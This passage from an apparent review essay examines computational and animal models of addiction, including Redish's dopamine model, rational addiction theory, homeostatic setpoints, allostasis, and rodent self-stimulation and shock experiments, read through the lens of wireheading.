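This is strong evidence against a large surge, but weaker evidence against a small one. Redish's parameter values can be used in the account of blocking above, with the usual assumption that an animal adds up the predictions of all the cues present. With an error of 0.025, the light gains 0.0025 per pairing, or 0.15 after 60 pairings, compared with 1.06 if it had been paired with the drug on its own. The equations therefore predict incomplete blocking, which a modest experiment could easily fail to distinguish from complete blocking. At the values Redish chose, the model does not support the flat statement that cocaine should not show blocking.

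Jaffe, Pham and colleagues (2014), in *The Absence of Blocking in Nicotine High-Responders as a Possible Factor*, argue that cocaine was the wrong drug to test. Cocaine slows the removal of released dopamine and tends to quiet the neurons that release it. Nicotine makes those neurons fire in bursts, which is how the brain seems to signal a prediction error. The point is reasonable, although Redish says he built his model on assumptions about cocaine.

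In the experiment, 134 male rats received either food or infusions of nicotine as a reward. For ten days, some rats had a first cue paired with their reward, while for the others the cue and the reward came at separate times. Over the next four days, every rat had 60 pairings of a second cue with the reward, and the first cue continued as before. Finally, the rats could press two levers, one of which switched on the second cue. A rat that had learned nothing about the second cue would press both levers equally, so that cue's lever would get a 0.5 share of the presses.

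Blocking occurred with food. The share was 0.69 for rats whose first cue had come at separate times from the food, and 0.59 for rats whose first cue already predicted it. With nicotine, the shares were 0.55 and 0.57, and Jaffe and colleagues interpreted the similar results as an absence of blocking. But neither nicotine share differed reliably from 0.5. Both nicotine groups had barely learned about the second cue, so there was little learning for blocking to reduce.

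They then looked at the quarter of the nicotine rats that had responded most to the first cue. The second cue's share of these rats' presses was 0.74, down from 0.91 for the first. In the matching food rats, the share fell from 0.92 to 0.66. The drop was statistically significant for food but not for nicotine. With only seven rats in the nicotine group, however, a nonsignificant fall of 0.17 is poor evidence that there was no fall. Choosing rats for high first scores also makes lower second scores likely in both groups. Blocking is less dependable than textbooks suggest, and some researchers have failed to find it with ordinary rewards.

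Redish's 2021 chapter overstates what this experiment shows. He writes that most rats showed normal blocking for nicotine, and that the high responders showed it for food but not for nicotine, exactly as his model predicts. But no rat received both rewards, so the experiment didn't compare blocking for food and nicotine in the same animal. Blocking may still fail in a susceptible minority, but testing this would require repeating the study with many more rats.

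In *Learning that a cocaine reward is smaller than expected*, Marks, Kearns and colleagues (2010) tested the model without the complications of a second cue. They trained rats on two levers that delivered equal doses of cocaine, then removed one lever and reduced the dose from the other. An animal that learns normally should come to value the remaining lever less. Redish's agent should value it more with every dose, because even half a surge is a positive error. By Redish's own account, the results did not fit his model.

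He suggests that most animals keep the drug in their bodies at a satisfying level, as models based on homeostatic reward predict, and that his own model describes the few that become addicted. That could be right, and it would explain why experiments that average over all their rats keep contradicting his model. But it gives up his original claim that the drug's action on dopamine is enough to cause addiction, because some difference between individuals must also determine whether the dopamine surge affects learning.

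A drug can also be rewarding without dopamine. *Rethinking computational models of addiction* (Manu, 2025) cites mice that lack dopamine and still come to prefer cocaine. A study in *Neuron*, whose abstract appears in Neuroscience News' *How Cocaine Rewires Brain’s Reward System*, found that people with cocaine addiction had weaker brain responses to prediction errors than other people. Redish's model does not predict these weaker responses, because it adds a surge when the drug arrives and leaves the rest of learning healthy.

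### Can the value really rise forever?

Redish thought it "highly unlikely" that a drug's value grows without limit, since the brain can compensate for too much dopamine. He proposed multiplying every reward and every dopamine surge by 0.99^n, where n is the number of doses so far. He reports that the agents then behaved much as before, but all their values stayed finite.

With the correction and the learning rate used above, the drug's value levels off at about 1.0. Without the correction, it had reached 3.41 after 1,000 doses and was still climbing. But the factor also shrinks the natural rewards. Suppose the agent takes the drug and a natural reward equally often. After 100 doses, the drug is worth 0.91 and the natural reward about 0.41. After 500, the drug is worth 1.0 and the natural reward less than 0.01. The agent can learn that food has become less rewarding, because disappointment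 still lowers food's value as usual, but it can't learn the same about the drug. The drug's value no longer grows without limit, but natural rewards become nearly worthless beside it, which is perhaps closer to how addiction looks from outside.

Dezfouli and colleagues prefer a correction whose role in learning is clearer. Their agent compares each reward with a baseline. This baseline is the agent's recent average reward plus an amount that drifts up with every dose and back down with natural rewards. They base the drift on experiments in which rats with long access to cocaine needed more stimulation before their reward systems responded. The agent subtracts the baseline from the error, outside the "max", so a high enough baseline cancels the surge. In their simulations, the drug's value rises and then declines somewhat, and cocaine shows blocking. The higher baseline also reduces the agent's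 response to natural rewards and makes it less willing to wait for larger ones.

Their agent still ends up taking the drug despite punishment, provided the drug's ordinary reward is large enough to begin with. In Redish's model, a tiny surge was enough, given time. So compulsive-looking behaviour can come from a learner whose error signal does eventually fall to about zero.

### Addiction as a rational plan

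Sixteen years before Redish, the economists Becker and Murphy (1988) explained addiction without assuming any defect in the learner. In *A Theory of Rational Addiction*, they argue that even strong addictions are usually rational, in the sense that the user has stable preferences, looks ahead and follows a consistent plan to maximize lifetime satisfaction.

In their theory, past use leaves behind a stock of lasting effects, S, which they call consumption capital. Current use, c, adds to the stock, and a fraction w of it wears off in each unit of time:

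rate of change of S = c − wS

For a harmful drug, a larger stock lowers the user's earnings and general satisfaction, but it can also make the next dose more worth having. The rational user knows both facts. The full price of a dose is therefore what the dealer charges plus the money value of the harm to come. Becker and Murphy call a person potentially addicted if using more now leads that person to use more later, which happens when

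(ρ + 2w) × a > b

Here ρ measures how strongly the person favours the present over the future, a measures how much a larger stock raises the appeal of the next dose, and b measures how steeply the harm mounts as the stock grows. Suppose w = 0.3, a = 1 and b = 0.65. For a person with ρ = 0.1, the left side is 0.7, so the person is potentially addicted. For a perfectly patient person, with ρ = 0, it is only 0.6, so that person is not potentially addicted. If a were 1.2, the perfectly patient person would be potentially addicted too. Becker and Murphy stress that a person need not favour the present to become addicted.

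When the effect is strong, moderate use becomes unstable. Someone slightly above a certain level uses more and more, and someone slightly below it drifts to abstinence. This explains why few people use highly addictive drugs in small, steady amounts, and why people who quit often stop abruptly.

Redish calls addiction "inherently irrational" and proposes using price to decide between his theory and rational addiction. He takes rational addiction to imply that demand for drugs is about as sensitive to price as demand for other goods, whereas in his model that sensitivity declines with use. By 2021, however, he described growing insensitivity to price as a feature of both theories. A better test comes from Becker and Murphy's prediction that addicts respond more to a permanent price change than to a temporary one. Redish's agent learns only from costs it has already experienced, so news that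 a tax will last for years would not affect its drug use.

But even if users plan ahead, the plan may not be good for them. *Is Addiction "Rational"?* (Gruber and Koszegi, 2000) changed one assumption in the theory by giving smokers inconsistent preferences over time. Such a smoker wants to smoke today but not tomorrow, then wants to smoke again when tomorrow comes. The altered theory makes the same predictions about looking ahead, but it also implies that governments should tax a pack of cigarettes by at least a dollar more to offset the harm smokers do to their own later interests. A person's purchases can therefore look equally far-sighted whether or not they serve that person's interests.

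### An error that correct learning leaves in place

In Becker and Murphy's model, a user values a dose at what it is worth to them, including future harm, and further experience would not change that value. In Redish's model, after 1,000 doses the agent behaves as if a dose were worth 3.41, although its ordinary reward is still 1.0, and each new dose widens the gap. This suggests that an observer could recognise a hijacked learning signal by an error that remains however accurately the agent has learned what it will get.

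Persistent errors distinguish the drug from the sweetener of the previous section, whose errors disappear once experience corrects the brain's estimate. But uncertain rewards also produce persistent errors. A slot machine that pays 2 half the time and otherwise nothing keeps producing errors of +1 and −1 even for an expert player, though they average zero. The signal is hijacked only if the average error stays above zero while the reward itself stays the same.

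A drug may still act on the learning signal even if no such error is found. Under Redish's own correction, the surge shrinks to less than 1% of its original size after 500 doses, and in Dezfouli and colleagues' model the rising baseline cancels it. In both cases the brain has become less responsive, but the agent still prefers the drug. Researchers who measure only long-term users could miss the cause completely, so they should look for the error early in use, after the animal has learned to expect the drug but before its brain has had time to compensate.

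Finding such an error also would not show that anything bad has happened. In a 2021 chapter, Redish distinguishes dysfunction, where a system does not work as intended, from harm, and cites synaesthesia, in which people may see colours when they hear sounds, as a dysfunction that harms nobody. A surge attached to a drink of clean water would produce the same lasting error as one attached to cocaine, but that error might benefit a dehydrated animal.

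The mark also fails to detect the most familiar kind of wireheading. Suppose a program writes a reward of 100 into its own memory at every step and learns at the rate used above. Its first prediction error is 100, but after 100 steps the error is below 0.003. The program's learning signal works perfectly, and the program has correctly learned that tampering yields a reward of 100.

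## Drugs that move the setpoint

Rats that can give themselves cocaine for one hour a day take roughly the same amount every day, while rats with six hours a day take more and more. In Redish's model every dose adds to the drug's value, so the one-hour rats should escalate too, but more slowly. *Cocaine addiction as a homeostatic reinforcement learning disorder* (Keramati, Durand and colleagues, 2017) explains the difference by extending the homeostatic theory of reward. Its simulated rats calculate reward correctly and learn from it normally, but cocaine changes the setpoint used in the calculation.

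### A fast effect and a slow one

In the model, an infusion of cocaine quickly raises an internal variable that the brain regulates, and the variable falls as the body clears the drug. The proposed variable is the background level of dopamine in the striatum, the part of the forebrain that includes the nucleus accumbens. An animal below its setpoint finds the infusion rewarding because it reduces the drive, as a meal does for a hungry animal. But each infusion also raises the setpoint slightly, and the setpoint drifts back down when the animal goes without cocaine. Keramati and colleagues let the setpoint range from 100 to 200, and their agents start each session with the variable at 0.

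The drug is cleared by first-order elimination, meaning the body removes a fixed fraction of what remains each minute, so doubling the setpoint doubles the intake needed to hold it. Suppose the fraction is 5% and each infusion adds 50 units. To keep its drug level near 100 units, an animal has to replace about 5 units a minute, which takes six infusions an hour. At 200 units, it has to replace about 10 units a minute, which takes twelve.

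Reaching the setpoint from 0 also takes about four infusions in quick succession instead of two. Real rats begin their sessions with a burst like this, called loading, and then space their infusions evenly. If each infusion were twice as large, the animal in the example would need half as many, for the same total. Rats do nearly the same when researchers change the dose.

A higher setpoint also makes cocaine more rewarding. With the squared drive used earlier, an agent at 0 with a setpoint of 100 has a drive of 10,000. Its first infusion lowers the drive to 2,500, for a reward of 7,500. Once the setpoint has risen to 200, the same infusion lowers the drive from 40,000 to 22,500, for a reward of 17,500. The first dose is more rewarding because the agent is worse off, by its own measure, whenever it is sober.

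### Why six hours and not one

In experiments that Serge Ahmed and George Koob published in 1998 and 1999, rats with one hour of access to cocaine a day kept their intake low and stable, while rats with six hours increased theirs over days to a level 200% above that of the one-hour rats. *Protracted Abstinence From Extended Cocaine Self-Administration Is Associated With Hypodopaminergic Activity* reports the same difference between long and short access in another group of rats.

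Taken literally, 200% above means three times as much, but a setpoint that can only double explains just a twofold increase. On these figures, the model matches the shape of the escalation but underestimates its size.

It produces the split by balancing the setpoint's rise during a session against its recovery afterwards. Suppose, as a simplification, that the setpoint rises by 1.4 units for each hour with cocaine and falls by 0.2 units for each hour without it, but never goes below 100.

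| Daily access | Rise in session | Fall over the rest of the day | Net change per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 1.4 | up to 4.6 | none, once back at 100 |
| 3 hours | 4.2 | 4.2 | none |
| 6 hours | 8.4 | 3.6 | +4.8 |
| 12 hours | 16.8 | 2.4 | +14.4 |

With these numbers, six hours a day raises the setpoint from 100 to 200 in three weeks, and twelve hours a day does so in one week. Keramati and colleagues' full simulation also has a threshold of three hours. Wee and colleagues found in 2007 that rats escalate only if sessions reach some minimum length, and that beyond this minimum, they escalate faster with longer sessions.

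With three hours of access a day, the setpoint's rise and recovery cancel, so a rat that has already escalated should stay escalated, while one that never escalated should stay low, even after weeks on the same schedule. Shorter access should bring the setpoint down, and escalated rats did gradually take less when researchers cut them back to an hour a day, and less still at an hour a week. In the simulation, though, five weeks of shorter access was not enough for a full recovery.

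A newer result fits the threshold less well. Ramborger, Mosquera and colleagues (2026), in *Incentive salience, not psychomotor sensitization or tolerance, drives escalation of cocaine self-administration*, gave 37 genetically varied rats two-hour sessions before moving them to six hours. The rats already took more cocaine in the second two-hour session than in the first, and their intake stayed higher. Some of that increase may come from the rats learning what the lever does, which the simulated agents didn't have to learn.

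### Punishment and relapse

Long-access rats, which can take cocaine for six hours, return to it sooner after punishment than rats with one hour of access. When Ahmed paired infusions with electric shocks for one 45-minute session, both groups quickly took less. After the shocks stopped, the six-hour rats returned to their old rate within one session, while the one-hour rats were still taking less than before three sessions later.

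In the model, both kinds of agent treat a shock as a fixed penalty and keep expecting it. The six-hour agent's drive is just large enough that it still presses occasionally and learns that the shocks have ended. Some of the one-hour agents never press again, so they never learn this. Keramati and colleagues describe the rats' quick return to pressing as a model of compulsive drug seeking, but their agent produces it by weighing rewards against penalties in the normal way. The compulsion is also rather mild, since the shocks deterred both groups equally while they lasted.

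Their account of relapse relies more on learning. In an experiment by Mihindou and colleagues (2011), rats with a long history of six-hour access spent ten days with a lever that no longer did anything. Each day had five 45-minute blocks, and the rats received a free injection of cocaine at the start of each of the last three, in rising doses. On the first day, pressing died out during the two blocks without cocaine, then came back after each injection. After the largest dose, it took five to ten minutes to peak.

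The simulated agents behave the same way because they treat being on cocaine as a different situation from being sober. They have learned that the lever does nothing when they are sober, but an injection puts them back in the situation where pressing it used to deliver cocaine. A large injection takes them past the setpoint, where more cocaine would be punishing, so they wait for the level to fall.

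Over the ten days, the rats stopped responding to the injections. In the simulation, this happens while the setpoint is still high, because the agent has only learned that the lever does nothing in either situation. Keramati and colleagues therefore predict that a rat given cocaine again would return to its escalated intake within one six-hour session, even though its lever pressing on day ten would suggest it had recovered.

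### A cut in the dose

In *Transition to drug addiction*, Ahmed and Koob (2005) modelled cocaine use as the correction of a gap between the reward system's actual and desired responsiveness. In their model and others like it, the animal takes another dose as soon as the level falls to the setpoint. A reward-maximising agent waits longer. Suppose the setpoint is 100 and a dose adds 50. A dose at 100 would take the agent to 150, farther from the setpoint. A dose at 75 would take it to 125, which is just as far from the setpoint as before, so the reward is zero. The agent therefore waits until it is below 75, and its level moves up and down around the setpoint instead of staying above it.

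This difference shows up if the dose suddenly shrinks to an eighth of its size, or 6.25 units. The agent at 75 gets far less than it expected and needs about four quick doses to climb back to 100 before settling into a steady, faster rhythm. An animal that always responds at 100 has no shortfall to make up, so it should change directly to the faster rhythm.

Keramati and colleagues tested this on 21 rats in two-hour sessions, with 1 mg per infusion in the first hour and 0.125 mg in the second. After the dose dropped, the first two gaps between infusions were significantly shorter than the later ones, as their model predicts.

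This is decent evidence against the older models, but there are other possible explanations. Animals often respond in a burst when a reward they are used to stops coming, whether or not the reward meets a regulated need. The analysis also uses each rat's latest three sessions, so the rats had probably experienced the cut before, while the simulated agent has no advance information about it.

A second prediction is that rats with a higher setpoint should start pressing at a smaller dose, since even a small dose is worth something to them, and should also reach a higher peak rate. In existing data from 17 rats, those that started pressing at smaller doses tended to reach higher peak rates.

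### Did the setpoint really move?

If the model is right, the drug has changed the setpoint of a rat that has escalated its intake, and the rat is regulating well towards the new setpoint, like the earlier agent with a preferred level of nicotine. The rat would therefore pass a test for wireheading based only on whether behaviour reduces drive, as would a thirsty mouse drinking water.

Most of the evidence that cocaine moves a rat's setpoint is the drug-taking that the move is supposed to explain. Keramati and colleagues acknowledge that the only objective measure of a rat's distance from its setpoint is how much cocaine it takes. The problem also applies to rats that have never had cocaine. The drug would be worthless to them if they were already at their setpoint, yet most laboratory rats learn to take it. Keramati and colleagues suggest that life in a bare cage leaves rats understimulated,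 and point out that rats in richer surroundings use drugs less. This is reasonable support, though other theories can explain it too.

Brain stimulation provides a more independent measure. Dezfouli and colleagues based their drifting baseline on the finding that rats with long access to cocaine need more stimulation before their reward systems respond. According to *The dark side of emotion*, the amount needed rose from session to session in rats with six hours of access and stayed flat in rats with one hour. The rise came before the escalation in cocaine intake and correlated closely with it.

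However, a less responsive reward system is not quite the same as a higher setpoint. *Differential effects of acute and chronic antagonist and an irreversible antagonist treatment* suggests that escalation may be ordinary tolerance, in which a rat with fewer dopamine receptors needs more cocaine for the same effect. Escalated rats hold their dopamine at a higher level than before, so cocaine has not simply lost its ability to raise dopamine. But a rat with fewer receptors would also need more dopamine for the same effect, so this finding is consistent with both explanations.

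Keramati and colleagues' proposal about the brain blurs the difference further. They think rats really regulate the output of certain neurons in the nucleus accumbens that dopamine excites. Long use of cocaine may make these neurons less active, and the rat raises its dopamine to compensate. On that account, the setpoint for dopamine has moved but the setpoint for the neurons' output has not, so whether a drug has moved the setpoint can depend on which link of the reward channel one measures. The direct evidence is also mixed. People with cocaine addiction and monkeys with long exposure to the drug have fewer available dopamine D2 receptors, but studies of rats whose cocaine intake has escalated have not consistently found this loss.

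Ramborger and colleagues tested for tolerance differently, by measuring how far each rat ran after a fixed injection of cocaine. Over the experiment, this distance fell for 22 rats and rose for 14, and the two groups took the same amount of cocaine. Running is a poor measure of reward, so this is only weak evidence against a change in the reward system.

Another of their findings is harder to explain with the setpoint model. Before the lever came out, rats spent time near where it would appear, and the rats that did this most during the two-hour sessions took more cocaine in the first weeks of six-hour access. Once the rats had six-hour access, this searching was stronger after a weekend off than after a single night. In the model, a night is long enough for the drug to wear off, and extra days only let the setpoint fall, so the rats should have wanted cocaine slightly less on Mondays. Some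 other mechanism seems to make craving grow during abstinence.

### Habit or need

Most of this assumes that the rat presses because it expects the drug to meet a need. Rival theories hold that addiction turns drug use into a habit, meaning an action that a situation triggers regardless of the outcome's current value. If they are right, an addicted animal isn't regulating anything, even towards a distorted setpoint.

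Keramati, Ahmed and Gutkin (2017), in *Misdeed of the need*, object that a habit can't produce evenly spaced infusions. Habits strengthen and weaken slowly, through repetition. An animal pressing from habit would therefore binge past the setpoint until enough unpleasant doses had weakened the habit, then stay away long after it needed the drug again. Rats instead keep an even rhythm, even after their intake has escalated. The paper adds that people often have to make complicated plans to get drugs. It concludes that a complete takeover by habit is unlikely, and that addiction instead changes an organism's needs and so reorders its goals.

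The argument about rhythm is weaker than it looks because it assumes that a habit can't depend on the state of the body. If a rat can feel the drug wearing off, that feeling could set off a habit just as a light or a sound could, and the presses would come at regular intervals. The same paper gives its agents this kind of ability when it explains relapse, by treating the state of being under the influence of cocaine as a cue.

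Defenders of the habit theory argue that drug use becomes habitual over time. Lim, Cardinal and colleagues (2019), in *Impairments in reinforcement learning do not explain enhanced habit formation*, describe a progression in which people first take a drug for its effects, then increasingly in response to cues, and finally can't return control to the goal-directed system when the situation demands it. Evidence that users sometimes plan is compatible with this progression.

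Their own evidence comes from 70 people with cocaine addiction and 55 healthy volunteers. Over 96 trials, the participants learned whether to press left or right for each of six animal pictures to earn points. The researchers then told them not to respond to some of the pictures, which no longer earned points. The patients responded to these pictures more often than the volunteers did, which the researchers count as slips into habit. The patients had also learned more slowly, but this wasn't enough to explain the slips.

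These results show a difference in how cocaine users act, but the reward was points, not cocaine. Most of the patients were also dependent on opiates, and the difference may have existed before they used any drug. Tobacco smokers don't show this difference on the same task, so addiction doesn't seem to require it.

The two theories could each be right about different moments. A smoker might light a cigarette at a bus stop out of habit and later cross town to buy more because of a need. A test based on drive would classify only the trip as regulation.

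### When moving the setpoint is healthy

Bodies often move their own setpoints. *Clarifying the Roles of Homeostasis and Allostasis in Physiological Regulation* (Ramsay and Woods, 2014) gives the examples of fever and of the fat that some animals put on and defend before migrating or hibernating. Peter Sterling and Joseph Eyer introduced the term allostasis in 1988 and defined it as stability through change.

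Sterling's main point is that regulation should anticipate needs. In *Predictive regulation and human design* (2018), he argues that correcting errors only after they occur wastes energy, while a brain that predicts needs has fewer and smaller errors to correct. His usual example is blood pressure. In *Allostasis* (2012), he explains that the standard view blames chronic high blood pressure on too much salt and water in too small a space, so doctors prescribe drugs to correct these problems. Sterling thinks the brain has come to expect a constant need for high pressure and is adjusting the kidneys, the blood vessels and the appetite for salt to match. He would reduce the demands on the person so that the brain predicts a lower need.

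Koob and Le Moal (2001), in *Drug Addiction, Dysregulation of Reward, and Allostasis*, apply the idea of allostasis to drugs, with more emphasis on its harm. They start from an older theory that a drug's pleasant effect sets off a slower, opposing reaction. If enough time passes between doses, the reaction fades and mood returns to normal. If the next dose comes too soon, the person starts from a lower point, and the baseline sinks with each round. The brain's stress systems push it lower still. Koob and Le Moal call the result an allostatic state, a lasting departure from the normal operating level with a new setpoint, and they call the accumulating damage allostatic load. The system appears stable but has no capacity left to handle further challenges.

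Sterling uses "allostasis" for efficient regulation, while Koob and Le Moal use it for stability maintained at some harm to the organism. Ramsay and Woods complain that the word has no agreed meaning, and note that physiologists had added movable setpoints to the concept of homeostasis about 25 years before Sterling and Eyer coined the word.

A simulation makes it possible to measure what a movable setpoint is worth. Khan (2025), in *[Social] Allostasis*, put groups of six simulated animals in a small world with food. Each has an energy level that it tries to hold at 0.7 and a need for company. Each also has a stress signal, modelled on the hormone cortisol, that rises when its needs go unmet and little food is in sight. In some groups, the energy setpoint responds to stress:

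change in setpoint = −2 × change in stress + 0.001 × (0.7 − setpoint)

If stress rises by 0.05, the setpoint drops by 0.1, from 0.7 to 0.6. Once stress is steady, the setpoint drifts back by a thousandth of the remaining distance at each step. It always stays between 0.5 and 1.

Khan compared these agents with others whose setpoints were fixed, and with a third type that also had a signal modelled on oxytocin, which made them harder to stress after friendly contact. The first world always had four pieces of food. The second went gradually from four down to one and back, and the third switched abruptly between four and one every 2,000 steps. Khan ran each combination of agent and world 24 times, for 30,000 steps each time.

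The agents with a movable setpoint lived about 13% longer on average than those with a fixed one, and the type with the social signal lived about 29% longer. The gaps were widest in the changeable worlds. The 13% gain is the result relevant to setpoints, and it was only just statistically significant. Much of the 29% gain came from the social signal, which acts on the stress threshold and on how agents judge each other.

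It is not obvious how a lower setpoint prolongs life. Khan suggests that the agents need less food, but in the published equations the setpoint affects how hungry an agent acts, not how fast it uses energy. Perhaps six agents sharing one piece of food live longer when each is less greedy.

Khan also measured how far the agents were from their setpoints, but this is much less useful here than length of life. An agent with an energy level of 0.5 can halve its deficit without eating by lowering its setpoint from 0.7 to 0.6. Lowering the setpoint can't directly lengthen its life, because an agent dies when its energy reaches zero, whatever its setpoint. The simulation leaves out any penalty for adapting, which Khan calls a critical limitation, so it can't show the stage at which, according to Koob and Le Moal, allostasis goes wrong.

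### Telling a useful shift from a harmful one

Physiologists can often tell whether a setpoint has moved. Ramsay and Woods describe a test by Christopher Gordon, which checks whether the body's responses oppose a change or promote it. Someone in a hot room sweats, which opposes the rise in temperature. Someone developing a fever shivers and reaches for a blanket, which promotes the rise. A rat that has escalated its drug intake works to reach a higher level of dopamine and stay there, so it behaves like the person with the fever. Gordon's test can detect a shift in setpoint, but it gives no reason to prefer one shift to another.

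The two cases may differ in whether the responses work together. In a fever, the shivering and the blanket both warm the body, whereas the rat's brain adapts to weaken the effect of cocaine while the rat's behaviour restores it. Ramsay and Woods note that standard models of homeostasis don't allow opposing responses to be active at the same time, so a conflict like this might be a sign of trouble.

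Reversibility doesn't separate self-regulation from reward tampering well. A fever passes, but the setpoint in the cocaine model also comes back down after enough abstinence. The speeds differ a good deal. With stress held steady, Khan's agents lose about 86% of a setpoint shift within 2,000 steps, the length of one spell of plenty or scarcity, whereas the simulated rats are still recovering after five weeks. A slow return can leave an animal adjusted to conditions that have ended, but an animal that has fattened up for hibernation needs its higher setpoint for months.

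The trigger for the shift is more informative. An infection or a food shortage exists whether or not the body responds to it, so the new setpoint reflects something about the world. The cocaine setpoint rises because the rat takes cocaine, and the higher it is, the more cocaine the rat takes. A loop like this can push the setpoint far from any useful level. But self-reinforcing shifts are not always disorders. A person who gets used to less salt has also moved a setpoint through their own behaviour, and the change makes it easier to keep eating less salt.

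This leaves the effect on the target variable, which must be something other than closeness to the setpoint. A good model for measuring this effect is Khan's comparison of how long agents with and without the shift live in the same world. For fever, the equivalent test is whether a warmer body clears the infection sooner.

A rat with a raised setpoint is worse off in a cage without cocaine. In a cage with plenty of it, the raised setpoint may do some good, since Keramati and colleagues see it as compensating for too much dopamine, and an unadapted brain might cope less well with the same doses. But the rat takes those doses partly because its setpoint has risen. In the model at least, the raised setpoint and the drug use that sustains it together leave the rat no better off than it would have been without cocaine.

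## What animal and human studies show about use, control and compulsion

A rat alone in a cage with a cocaine lever has little else to do, so its drug use doesn't show whether it could stop. To find out, experimenters punish the drug use or offer the animal an alternative. They usually call an animal compulsive if it carries on despite this, and in most drug experiments only a minority of animals do. The main exception is mice that can switch on their own dopamine neurons, more than half of which accept electric shocks to keep doing so.

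### Stimulation on demand

The experiments behind the word "wireheading" began in 1954, when James Olds and Peter Milner put electrodes into rats' brains and let the rats press a lever for a brief current. With the electrode in certain places, above all the septal area in the forebrain, the rats pressed repeatedly, but they soon stopped when the current was off. The review *Heroin and its metabolites* reports that heroin and morphine strengthen the effect of such stimulation, and that morphine still does so after weeks of rising doses. This is some evidence against the idea that the brain always learns to cancel a drug's effect.

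In a 1965 experiment by Aryeh Routtenberg and Janet Lindy, rats could eat for only one hour a day, and during that hour they could also press a lever for brain stimulation. Some rats with electrodes in the hypothalamus spent so much of the hour on stimulation that they starved, while rats with electrodes in the septal area ate enough to live. This is probably the best-known example of wireheading in an animal. The one-hour limit matters, though, because a rat that spent the hour on stimulation missed a whole day's food, while a rat with food always in reach could have had both.

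An electric current also excites every kind of neuron near the electrode, so these experiments could not show which cells mattered. Optogenetics can show this, because researchers give a mouse's dopamine neurons a light-sensitive protein and then make those neurons fire with laser light from an optical fibre. *Operant Self-Stimulation of Dopamine Neurons in the Substantia Nigra* (Rossi, Sukharnikova and colleagues, 2013) found that mice learned to press a lever for the laser alone. Mice that press for food slow down as they fill up, but these did not. When the researchers changed the number of presses required for each stimulation, the mice adjusted their pressing as if to hold the rate of stimulation steady. Pressing also seems to depend on its result. In *Phasic excitation of ventral tegmental dopamine neurons* (Ilango, Kesner and colleagues, 2014), mice quickly cut their pressing once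 it no longer brought stimulation.

Rats also take cocaine at a steady rate, which Keramati and colleagues explain by a setpoint for dopamine. The same explanation may apply to mice that press for laser stimulation. In *Sufficiency of Mesolimbic Dopamine Neuron Stimulation for the Progression to Addiction*, Pascoli, Terrier and colleagues (2015) injected trained mice with cocaine just before a 45-minute session. At the highest dose, the mice took about 30 stimulations instead of about 85, which would make sense if the cocaine had already supplied part of the dopamine they were pressing for. A high dose might also leave a mouse too agitated to press properly. If the setpoint explanation is right, both the mice and the rats were regulating their dopamine well while getting none of the things that dopamine normally signals.

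### Who puts up with shocks

Pascoli and colleagues then tested whether their mice would accept shocks to get laser stimulation. For twelve days, each mouse could earn up to 80 stimulations in a two-hour session, and the mice were soon earning all 80 within the first hour. Three shorter baseline sessions followed, then four in which every third stimulation came with a half-second foot shock. A new cue warned the mouse before each shock. The researchers had chosen a shock strong enough to stop mice from pressing for sugar water.

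Of the 34 mice, 23 kept their stimulation within 20% of the baseline, ten cut it by more than 80%, and one fell in between. In a similar experiment with cocaine, 5 of 22 mice persisted. With sugar water, none of 13 did, though two fell in between. The sugar comparison is limited because those mice had as much food as they wanted. A starving mouse might well accept shocks for sugar, and this would be reasonable because it needs the food.

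The mice that kept pressing for the laser despite the shock seem to have valued it no more than the mice that quit. Before the shocks began, Pascoli and colleagues had measured how many presses each mouse would make for one more stimulation, and the later persisters worked no harder than the later quitters. In a separate group, mice of both kinds were equally sensitive to pain. The persisters were more impatient, though: by the end of training, they pressed more often during the five seconds between earning a stimulation and receiving it, when pressing achieved nothing. This difference had developed during training, which suggests that vulnerability is not wholly inborn.

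The word "sufficiency" in the paper's title applies to the mice as a group, but not to every mouse. Although all of them had used up the same allowance of stimulation, almost a third gave it up when it became painful. Redish's model can't explain why these mice differed from the rest, just as it can't explain why only a minority of cocaine users become addicted.

Part of the difference lies in the orbitofrontal cortex, an area involved in decision-making, whose neurons were more excitable in the persisters. When Pascoli and colleagues used a drug to damp activity in this area, only 5 of 16 mice persisted. In later sessions without the drug, 14 of the same 16 did. The damped sessions always came first, so extra experience of the laser and the shocks may account for some of the increase. Later work from the same laboratory avoids that problem. Nature News' *Brain circuits of compulsive drug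 addiction identified* (2018) reports that the researchers strengthened the connections from the orbitofrontal cortex to the dorsal striatum, which helps control voluntary action. Mice that had given up then began to accept the shocks. Weakening the connections made persisters less willing to accept them, and both changes lasted six days.

Cocaine and the laser both work through dopamine, but the laser is harder to give up. *Synaptic mechanism underlying serotonin modulation of transition to cocaine addiction* (Li, Simmler and colleagues, 2021) tested whether this is because cocaine also raises serotonin, another chemical messenger. Among mice with an altered protein that stopped cocaine from raising serotonin, 14 of 25 kept taking the drug despite shocks, compared with 3 of 26 normal mice. Raising serotonin had the opposite effect in mice that worked for the laser. Of those given citalopram,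 an antidepressant that raises serotonin, 15% persisted despite shocks, compared with 60% of those given salt water. Neither change affected how eagerly the mice took their reward before the shocks started.

These results are the most informative on compulsion in mice, because the outcome changed while the amount the animals used did not. Serotonin appears to weaken signals from the orbitofrontal cortex to the dorsal striatum, making the connection less likely to strengthen permanently. Once it has strengthened, serotonin may come too late. When Li and colleagues gave persisters three days of a drug that activates the relevant serotonin receptor, the mice kept accepting shocks.

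The division into persisters and quitters seems reliable. *Superior colliculus modulates the compulsion in a model of addiction with foot-shock* reports the same division in mice that poked their noses into a hole instead of pressing a lever.

Heavy drug use may also damage the ability to learn from bad outcomes in general. In *Withdrawal from escalated cocaine self-administration impairs reversal learning*, Zhukovsky, Puaud and colleagues (2019) had rats choose between two holes, one of which delivered food, and switched the correct hole each time a rat had learned which one it was. Eight days after their last dose, rats that had sharply increased their cocaine intake were less likely to change holes after a choice that brought no food. Their response to choices that brought food was largely unchanged. In Redish's model, this fault is limited to learning about the drug, but in these rats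 it affected learning about food.

### Cocaine or something sweet

Punishment experiments still leave the animal with one source of reward, but Lenoir, Serre and colleagues (2007), in *Intense Sweetness Surpasses Cocaine Reward*, gave rats a choice between two. One lever delivered a dose of cocaine into a vein, and the other gave 20 seconds' access to water sweetened with saccharin. Each day, a rat tried each lever twice and then made eight choices, ten minutes apart, in which taking one reward meant losing the other. The saccharin was preferred by 94% of the rats, and the preference was already clear on the second day.

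Lenoir and colleagues tested most of the obvious explanations:

- Thirst was not the reason, since rats preferred cocaine to plain water.
- Raising the cocaine dose sixfold, to half the amount that causes convulsions, made no difference.
- Cocaine takes about six seconds to act, so the researchers delayed the saccharin by up to 18 seconds. The rats chose it slightly less often but still preferred it.
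- Eleven rats had first spent 18 days with six hours' access to cocaine, and their intake had more than tripled. None of them preferred cocaine after ten days of choosing.

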